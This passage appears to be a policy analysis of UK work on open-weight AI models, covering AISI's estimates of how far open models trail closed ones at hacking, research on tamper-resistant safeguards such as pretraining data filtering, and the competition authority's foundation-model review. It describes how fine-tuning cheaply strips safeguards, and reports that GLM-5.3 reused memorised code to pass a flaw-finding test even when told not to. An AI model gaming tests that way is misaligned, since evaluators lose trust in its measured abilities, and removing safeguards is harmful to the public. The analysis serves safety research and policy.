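Releasing evaluation tools also carries different risks from releasing model weights. Abbas and colleagues point out that someone could use the tools to make a model better at causing harm, since it is easier to improve something you can measure. But that person would still need the means to train a model and a capable model to start from, which published weights provide.

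Inspect is nevertheless useful to people who rely on open-weight models. A bank or hospital can test a downloaded model on its own computers before using it, and test it again after fine-tuning, without asking AISI or the developer.

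## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, by UK measurements

In 2023 most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought open models would not catch up with the frontier laboratories. Open models are still behind, but AISI put the lag at only four to eight months in December 2025, using general tests, and at four to seven months for hacking in July 2026.

### How to calculate a lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models on a test can depend on the score used as the threshold. If the first closed model to score 50% comes out on 1 January and the first open-weight model to do so comes out on 1 June, the lag is five months. If the first models to score 70% come out on 1 March and 1 December, the lag at that score is nine months. If a closed model has reached 90% but no open-weight model has, the lag at that score is still growing.

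Using a different test can change the measured lag just as much. For example, the open-weight model of 1 June might be unusually good at mathematics and match a closed model from April, which would make the lag in mathematics about two months.

The lag can also be measured in two directions. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI started from each leading closed model and measured the time until the first open one matched it. An average of the completed pairs can be too short because it leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) instead starts from an open-weight model and looks back. It defines the lag as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had reached its score. This method always gives an answer, but it doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model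 is. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index and matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

The lag also grows between releases. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed.

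### The estimate in the Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI took its range of four to eight months from other organisations' data. The four-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for which AISI used eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual work. The eight-month figure comes from METR's tests, which measure the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete at least half the time. The tasks include software, machine learning and cyber security.

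AISI called the eight months an upper bound but didn't say why. One likely reason is that METR has tested only some open models, so an untested one might have caught up sooner.

AISI suggested two reasons for the difference between the figures. Developers behind the frontier may train their models more heavily for well-known tests, in which case the four-month figure understates how far open models trail. Alternatively, open models may be worse at long tasks, and both figures could be accurate. The METR figure is probably more useful for security, because a serious attack on a network is a long task.

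The gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025. After that, the trend varied by test. AISI thought the future gap would depend on the cost of training, open developers' access to computing, and whether those developers kept publishing. Meta's changes of plan in 2026 showed that past scores are a poor guide to whether developers will keep publishing.

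In this chapter, AISI used "open-source" only for models whose developers publish the code and training process as well as the weights. Few leading models meet that definition, so AISI's figures presumably include models whose developers published only the weights.

### The July 2026 study of hacking

The lags in AISI's July study are the gaps between the release dates of the models it matched. On the narrow tasks, AISI found a lag of four months, because GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, at all four levels of difficulty. Opus 4.5 was matched on the narrow tasks by DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, and on the simulated company network by GLM-5.2, released a little under seven months later.

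The headline estimate of four to seven months understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails closed models. On the network it was at least seven months behind, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old.

Few of the tasks were difficult, too, with only eight of the 70 narrow tasks at the hardest level and 18 at the easiest. AISI chose these 70 from a suite of 96 so it could compare the results with older ones. The result is more convincing because AISI also ran the full suite with a limit of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

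The narrow tasks may become less useful for measuring the lag. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest of these tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Once a closed model succeeds on almost every task, the tasks cannot measure how much better it is than an open model that also does well, so the lag can look shorter than it is.

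In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months, so the gap had apparently narrowed since then. But AISI did not publish detailed results for those models, and two newer models are weak evidence of a trend.

AISI warned against drawing conclusions about any other capability from the study. An open-weight model could be four months behind at hacking and a year behind at biology, or the reverse. AISI also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, which was one of the largest it had seen. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched only closed models that predated that jump.

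### Epoch AI's estimate of four months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, then averaged the gaps.

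The estimated lag depends on what "significantly better" means. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its test scores and recalculated the index. If the open-weight model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. This rule is lenient, since a model that scores lower in 90% of the samples still passes. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

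For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up under the stricter rule, but it may well have under the lenient one, because its confidence interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

Epoch's estimate of four months and AISI's of four to seven months therefore don't conflict. Epoch measured general ability, used a lenient rule and included the time spent waiting for the next open model. AISI measured hacking and counted from the open model's release. The results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2.

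| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Epoch's estimate of the gap also widened slightly, from an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's narrowed. A minister worried about cyber-attacks should give more weight to hacking tests. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That lag is in the middle of AISI's range.

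### Kimi K3 and later models

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July did not state a lag in months, but one of its results allows a rough estimate. Mythos Preview, from April, was the first closed model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, but in only one of ten attempts, compared with six for Mythos Preview. The lag was therefore about three months if the threshold is one success in ten, but Kimi K3 had not caught up if the threshold is success in most attempts.

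The assessment also estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, but from ExploitBench alone. NIST noted that this made the estimate less certain than those for other models. AISI had planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, which would give a better comparison.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. By the company's own unverified figures, the model scored 84.5% at finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. On ExploitBench, which requires turning flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai could therefore claim to have caught up by choosing the first test, but the second matters more to a potential victim.

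Anthropic ran ExploitBench itself and compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic sells closed models and was arguing that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

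Epoch's index for hacking gives a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's July range, so it doesn't suggest that the gap in hacking has kept narrowing.

In the newest general figures, from 3 December, Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models at release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The best Chinese open-weight model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one. His method counts only closed models that the public can use, not those that a developer keeps for itself or for selected customers.

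### The lag as time to prepare

AISI argues that the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Once a closed model can break into a certain kind of system, companies have time to fix their systems before an open-weight model can do the same, and those with access to the closed model can use it to find their weaknesses. Tests of closed models therefore indicate which capabilities anyone may soon be able to download.

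The April releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 allow a rough check of this lag. If open models trail by four to seven months, they should match those two between August and November 2026. Anthropic's test suggests that GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome's software by about the start of that period, but Barry's broader measure suggests that open models were still some way behind. The lag gives a reasonable date for planning, although open models catch up sooner on some abilities than on others.

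Defenders also have less time than the lag suggests, because AISI needs to test the closed model and share its findings before companies can act on them. Testing before release gives defenders some extra time. If a developer withholds a model from AISI, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, Britain may know little about what the model can do until much of the lag has passed. People can already download GLM-5.2, so its published lag comes too late to warn about that model, but it helps estimate when the next closed model's abilities will become freely available.

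A lag of the same length can also mean a larger difference in ability if progress speeds up. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks closed models can complete become about 1.8 times as long in four months and about 2.8 times as long in seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and Help Net Security reported that AISI did not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

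A short lag limits what a company can achieve by restricting its best model. Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted organisations, but an open-weight model may have similar abilities within a year, so the restriction is much less useful if those organisations don't use the time to repair software. Open developers can also delay release slightly, as Z.ai planned to do by spending about two weeks on security checks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

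The National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. The advice is sensible whether the lag is four months or eight, because work that takes a year has to start before anyone knows which model will make it urgent.

### Objections based on scores, costs and real use

One objection to these estimates is that a high score does not always reflect the ability a test is meant to measure. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attack scenarios, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. But in a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in public code, the model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).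 It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when told not to.

Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this makes the lag look too short only if open models benefit more. Epoch AI thinks they might, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. But AISI's tests probably understated what GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro can do, which would make the lag look too long.

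Running costs also complicate the comparison. AISI gave models equal numbers of tokens, but attackers are limited by money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the figures were $6.12 and $15.17. Attackers who spent the savings on longer attempts could make up some of the open models' lag. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks more than three times as long when given five times as many tokens, but it is unclear whether open models benefit as much.

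But open models are not always cheaper. In 2025 CAISI found that an American closed model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. CAISI compared the small GPT-5-mini with the very large DeepSeek V3.1. This is fair for a customer who only cares about results, but it doesn't show that closed models are generally cheaper.

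Size also limits who can run an open-weight model. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, 40 times as much as a model with 70 billion. Few people can run that at home, though a well-funded group can rent the computers. Ordinary criminals will therefore not be able to run such a model privately until some time after its weights are released.

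Open models' usefulness can also lag behind their scores. Raschka's method puts DeepSeek-R1 only 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one" had used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, the paper judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. Businesses need a reliable model for such work, but criminals can often manage with a less reliable one because they can run a cheap model again when it fails.

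## The institute's research on making open-weight models safer

AISI studies whether developers can make open-weight models less dangerous before publishing them. In 2025 its researchers wrote a guide to the available methods. They also worked with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that develops open models, to test one of the most promising methods.

### Why a closed model's safeguards do not survive publication

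A developer can protect a closed model with filters, account checks and updates only while it runs the model itself. Once the weights are published, the only safeguards left are those trained into them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that a developer can roll back a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

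Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training and data, so a safeguard's usefulness depends largely on how difficult and expensive it is to undo.

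### AISI's classification of safeguards

AISI divides the methods into safeguards built into the model, tools released with it, and procedures for the developer to follow.

| Group | Method | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | Training-data curation | Stops the model from learning harmful material | Filters make mistakes |
| In the model | Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Suppresses harmful abilities and makes them harder to restore | Attackers can undo current methods quickly |
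| In the model | Model provenance | Identifies a model and traces its copies | People can evade it with some effort |
| Released with the model | Watermarks and metadata on outputs | Show that AI made a text or image | People can remove them |
| Released with the model | Filters and monitoring tools | Catch harmful requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Procedure | Full-access audit | Estimates the worst harm an altered model could do | Does not itself make the model safer |
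| Procedure | Documentation | Helps outsiders study the model | Relies on the developer's candour |
| Procedure | Staged release | Reveals problems before the weights are public | Delays the release |
| Procedure | Customer checks | Let the developer choose who gets access | Stop working once copies circulate |
| Procedure | Withdrawal and replacement | Slows the spread of a harmful model | Existing copies remain |
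| Procedure | No open release of high-risk models | Avoids many of the risks | Gives up the benefits of openness |

AISI's researchers gave their highest ratings to data curation, because it can reduce the risk of a release, and to full-access audits, because they measure that risk before the developer decides whether to go ahead. The two methods work well together because a developer who filters the data needs an audit to find out whether the filtering worked, and an audit is more useful if the developer can act on a bad result.

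Tools that users can switch off are still worth releasing. AISI notes that they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that businesses can build them into their own products. For example, a company that uses a downloaded model in a customer-service chatbot has no reason to remove a filter that blocks embarrassing replies.

AISI compares model provenance to fingerprinting. Provenance methods can help investigators identify which model somebody used, but they don't prevent the harm. AISI thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms that distribute models to adopt the methods. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about the technology, because ordinary changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or compression, can make current watermarks undetectable. Current methods would also need millions of comparisons to trace the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face.

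Researchers have also discussed unusual forms of staged release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, lock the model to particular hardware, or release it in encrypted form. Current encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a typical language model has. A trial period behind an API, which British officials suggested before Bletchley, is much easier.

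### Deep Ignorance: the hypothesis and the filter

Developers add most safeguards to a model's weights at the end of training, after the model has acquired dangerous knowledge. They teach it to refuse harmful requests, or try to suppress what it knows. Further training can often bring the knowledge back quickly, which suggests that the safeguards had not removed it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative. They hypothesised that an attacker would have much more trouble getting harmful behaviour out of a model that had never learned the dangerous material. They tested this in biology, using fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

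The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. These research models were less capable than other open-weight models of similar size. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on versions with much of the relevant biology removed.

The filter has up to two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for terms on a blocklist and immediately keeps the documents with too few of them, about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small language model reads the rest and judges whether they concern the unwanted subject, so a news story that mentions a pathogen only in passing can stay. Running this model took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main one.

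The two main filtered models used only the blocklist for the first 500 billion tokens, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They differed in the final 50 billion tokens, where developers typically concentrate high-quality and specialist text. The "strong" filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.4% of documents, while the "weak" filter added the second stage and removed 5.0%.

### How well the filtered models resisted tampering

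The researchers had difficulty measuring what a model did not know. They started from a public multiple-choice test on which a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

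For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This technique, one of the best existing defences that developers can add after training, disrupts the model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Before any tampering, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the harder version, where the filtered models did no better than chance.

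The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models further on specialist biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. They were the most resistant models in all but one of the tampering tests.

Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. This may be the most useful result for businesses, since a company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

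O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did no worse on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology, but warned that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Filtering would presumably do more harm to a model intended for biologists.

### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information it is given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A model that can search the web might therefore find information that was filtered out of its training data. This matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training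 and supplied text.

Filtering also appears to be effective at removing knowledge but not general tendencies. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of its training documents, to answer a specialist question, but doesn't need such facts to be abusive.

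Hacking is a harder case for filtering than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap as an open question. It matters for Britain because the best evidence for filtering comes from biology, while the tests AISI has published on named open-weight models concern hacking. Those tests are the best evidence of what the models can do.

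The Deep Ignorance researchers also trained the models on false information about biology, expecting this to make the models even more resistant. They had another AI model rewrite thousands of documents to include errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed these into the final stage of training. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspected that the documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

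### Follow-up studies in 2026

Resisting ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement on earlier defences, but that much fine-tuning isn't much work for an attacker. The 300 million tokens it uses are less than 0.1% of the text used to train the models. In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Several of these researchers work at AISI.

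Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that obtaining this text could be the main obstacle. The datasets and tests for the harmless stand-in cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But they did not know how good an attacker's data would need to be.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which scientists use in biotechnology. These models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and their training data are much easier to get. The researchers trained models of up to three billion parameters without viral proteins. The larger ones were clearly worse at several tasks involving viruses, but their other abilities were largely intact. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model.

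The cost rose with the size of the model, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. But the researchers concluded that filtering alone was not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or the data might also be necessary. They found controlling data somewhat promising, because the models mostly needed examples from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family and could learn little about it from others.

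The same month, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the Deep Ignorance result more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse under different conditions, although they did few runs with a small training budget. The Deep Ignorance researchers had already acknowledged that stronger attacks than theirs probably existed.

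Other researchers have tried to improve on filtering. In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) described a method that removes documents on a subject and also uses some of them to train the model away from that subject throughout pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi used ordinary medicine as a harmless test case. In a model with about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone.

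The twentyfold improvement is impressive, and the advantage was larger in bigger models, but 2.1 million tokens is still very little text. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the amount of retraining a model appears to resist depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing in general, while *Deep Ignorance* tested models on narrow specialist questions.

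Together, these studies support using filtering to prevent accidents and to hinder people who lack data or skill, but not relying on it against a well-equipped laboratory or a foreign state, either of which can easily afford $100.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues, four of whom list AISI as their employer, set out 16 unsolved technical problems in August 2026. The problems cover training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of altered models, staged release and model tracing.

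One open question is whether models can infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. If larger models are better at this, developers will have to filter more training data as their models improve, and will lose more useful material too. Another is whether filtering works reliably outside small experiments. The paper cites a study in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, but developers usually disclose too little about their filters for outsiders to explain why results differ.

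Claims about tamper-resistant training have also tended to weaken when outsiders test them. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. Most tests also use only fine-tuning, although a model can be altered in other ways. This is a strong argument for having someone other than the developer conduct the audit.

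The paper also surveys what developers say they do. The authors read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of text models released in 2025:

- Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two.
- One, gpt-oss, reported tests of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning, as AISI recommends.
- None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing the model.

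A developer may do more than it reports, so this is a survey of disclosure and not of safety.

AISI has written an example checklist of questions that a developer could answer to summarise how it managed the risks of an open-weight release. If developers published their answers, outsiders could see which precautions each developer had skipped, though they would still need a way to check the answers.

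### The status of AISI's advice

The guide's last option is not to release high-risk systems with open weights, which AISI says can be "a strong defence" against many of the risks. This is one item in a list of methods for developers, not a British policy against publishing dangerous models. The guide gives no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private. The staff who rated the methods also expected that future research might change their views.

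The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot enforce its advice. According to the government's page for the institute, its mission is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI, and its work is to conduct research and test mitigations. A developer that ignores the guide therefore breaks no British rule, though it may have to explain itself if something goes wrong.

Özcan and colleagues go further than AISI. They want the level of access to vary by model, with developers opening a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas AISI's guide leaves open who should bear it.

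### False assurance and the burden on developers

One objection to these safeguards is that they could make a risky release look safe. Casper and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which developers present ordinary or superficial work as a serious precaution. A company might filter its training data, announce that the model withstood thousands of steps of tampering, and publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. If somebody then undid the filtering for $100, the safeguard would have increased the risk.

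The 2026 studies make this a serious worry for the most capable models. But it is an objection to publishing the model, and a poor reason not to filter one that the company would have published anyway. AISI and its collaborators also recommend several layers of defence because they don't trust any single one. The company in this example could avoid most of the problem by having outsiders tamper with the model before releasing it and publishing the results, including what the tampering cost.

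Open developers can object that filtering and audits are too much work. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used little computing, but somebody had to build it, and a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Audits also need experts and computing. Many small developers can't filter the original training data because they begin with weights that another company has published. They could not comply if a government required filtering from everyone who releases a model.

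According to Casper and colleagues, private companies also currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The more careful company then bears the cost without preventing the harm.

The burden would be reasonable if it rose with a model's abilities. A company that spends hundreds of millions of pounds on training can afford an audit, while a student who adapts a small model to translate Welsh should not need one. Public research can also reduce the cost for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models, which other developers can build on, but kept the removed documents private as a precaution.

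## The competition authority's review of foundation models

In May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of foundation models, its preferred term for large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Safety checks matter to the CMA because a developer that has to pay for them before publishing a model may keep the weights private or never train the model, and either choice leaves customers with fewer suppliers.

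Sunak's white paper had just asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI. The CMA had also made foundation models a priority in its 2022 scan of future technologies, according to a CMA press release (2023). Its economic concern was that if businesses in many industries came to depend on a few models, the models' developers could charge too much or favour their own products. An open-weight model gives those businesses an alternative.

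The CMA published its first findings on 18 September 2023 in *AI Foundation Models*, after consulting more than 70 developers, business users, academics and other groups. It left safety, privacy and copyright mainly to other bodies. The report uses "open-source" loosely enough to cover a release of code and training data without weights, though most of its argument is about open-weight models.

### From chips to applications

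The CMA described a supply chain that starts with the companies providing what developers need, mainly computing, data, skilled staff and money. Nvidia was the main supplier of the specialised chips, and most developers rented computing from cloud companies. The developers come next in the chain, followed by the businesses that put models into products such as search engines and language lessons.

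Meta used 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days to train a 65-billion-parameter version of its first LLaMA model, the equivalent of running a single chip for about 118 years.

Some companies operate at every stage of the chain. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and builds them into its own products. A smaller developer may have to rent computing from a company that sells a rival model, and that company could hold the developer back by raising the price or giving its own staff the best chips.

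### How open models lower the cost of entry

A business that wants its own model can start from published weights and pay only for fine-tuning. The CMA quoted March 2023 estimates from the consultancy BCG that put the cost of building a leading model at $50 million to $90 million or more. BCG estimated that fine-tuning one on complex company data cost $1 million to $10 million or more, and that simpler fine-tuning cost $10,000 to $100,000.

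Fine-tuning was also getting cheaper. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. In March 2023 Vicuna's developers claimed that their fine-tuned open model, which had 13 billion parameters, achieved 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on scores given by another AI model, GPT-4. The CMA repeated the claim, but noted that such scores are subjective and that developers tend to choose flattering ones.

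The CMA's best argument is that even mediocre open models can limit what developers charge for closed ones. A shop can use a mediocre model to sort customer reviews or write product descriptions. If the developer of a closed model doubles its price, the shop can switch to an open one. That possibility gives the developer a reason not to double the price, even if the shop never switches. Economists call this a competitive constraint. It is much weaker where customers need the best performance available, and the CMA did not know how common that would be.

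### Better and worse outcomes

The CMA described two directions the market could take. In the better one, several independent firms compete to produce leading models, newcomers can get the computing power and data they need, and customers can choose between open and closed models. In the worse one, a handful of firms control the inputs, offer only closed models and sell them on unfair terms. Officials stressed that these were stylised outcomes, not forecasts.

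They identified six uncertainties that would affect the result:

- whether developers will need private data to compete
- whether models will keep getting larger
- whether a few general models will replace many specialised ones
- whether customers will need cutting-edge performance
- whether large companies and early entrants have a lasting advantage
- whether open models will remain a key part of the market

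The last depends heavily on the others. If a leading model costs ten times as much to train, far fewer companies can afford to give one away. The worse outcome could also come about if developers of open models decided to stop publishing them, even if no one attacked open models.

### The principles and their bearing on openness

Bird & Bird's *Guiding the development of AI* lists the seven principles that the CMA proposed for the foundation model market in 2023. In April 2024 the CMA confirmed six, after merging "flexibility" into "choice".

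| Principle | What the CMA wanted | Bearing on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, computing, expertise and capital without undue restrictions | Helps newcomers train and run them |
| Diversity | A lasting range of business models and types of model | Mentions open models directly |
| Choice | Customers can decide how to use models and switch between them | Makes it easier to move to an open model |
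| Fair dealing | Firms avoid anti-competitive tying, bundling and favouring of their own products | Protects products built on open models |
| Transparency | Customers have the information they need about risks and limits | Outsiders can check claims about a model if they have its weights |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what their models produce | Hard to apply once strangers have altered the weights |

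Of the CMA's principles, diversity matters most for open-weight models. The CMA wanted "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed source models", according to Conventus Law's *Guiding the development of AI*. Diversity is a property of a market, so it is hard to say what the principle requires of any one company. Meta could close its next model without making the market much less diverse. If every other open developer then did the same, the market would lose the diversity the CMA wanted, but no company would clearly have broken a principle.

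Accountability could also discourage openness if regulators applied it strictly. A developer that has to answer for everything people do with its published weights has a strong reason not to publish them. The CMA hoped that firms might instead compete on accountability. A business worried about copyright claims, for example, might choose an open model with well-documented training data.

### What changed in April 2024

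Seven months after its initial report, the CMA was more worried about the market. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a press release, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." Her concerns were mainly about the largest technology companies.

The CMA was more encouraging about open models in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) than it had been before, calling them "an important force for competition and innovation". Prominent releases since September 2023 included Mistral's Mixtral, Google's Gemma and Databricks' DBRX. Other developers were building on open models. Abacus.AI, for example, had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-72B.

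The CMA cited a Stanford count of more than 120 foundation models released between September 2023 and March 2024, of which 52 were open-source and 21 closed or limited. Those two groups total 73, so more than 40 models are in neither. The count shows that developers were still publishing models, but it is weak evidence of how much competition closed models faced, because it gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as GPT-4.

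Small models had also improved. Officials heard that many uses don't need a large general model, and that some small models could already run on laptops and phones. This strengthens the competitive constraint, because a customer who can run a model on an ordinary device doesn't have to rent computing from one of the developer's rivals.

Businesses told the CMA that they might experiment with a closed model, which is easy to start using, and then move to an open one. Switching could save money and protect them if a closed developer withdrew the model their product relied on. However, most of the businesses the CMA asked about switching had not yet changed provider.

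### Whether open models stay open

In 2023 the CMA asked whether open developers could raise enough money to keep up. One prominent contributor had said it would stop developing foundation models. By 2024 officials were also paying attention to the well-funded firms behind many of the most capable open models. One organisation told the CMA that open development depended on large technology companies continuing to allow it.

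Companies that release open-weight models have commercial reasons to do so. Outside developers may improve a model that the company uses in its own products. A free model can also increase demand for something else the company sells, such as the computing needed to run it. These reasons may not last. The US Federal Trade Commission had warned of firms that are open at first, attract customers and data, and close their systems once the customers are locked in.

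Mistral looked like a possible example of a developer moving from open to closed models. It published its first models openly in 2023, then released its Large, Medium and Small models under paid commercial licences in early 2024. But in July 2024 it published the weights of Large 2 for research, and in December 2025 it released Large 3 under a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Meta's changes of plan in 2026 were similarly hard to predict.

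Licences can limit the benefit even when the weights are public. Meta allowed only research use of its first LLaMA model, so a start-up could study it but not legally build a business on it. Llama 2's licence permitted commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which are very few but include the rivals best able to challenge Meta. It also restricted the use of the model's outputs to improve other language models, which matters more to a small developer that wants to train a competitor on them.

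Stability AI's membership scheme had a much lower threshold. Its professional tier was for customers with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than a million monthly users. A start-up on this tier could therefore have to negotiate new terms just as it became successful.

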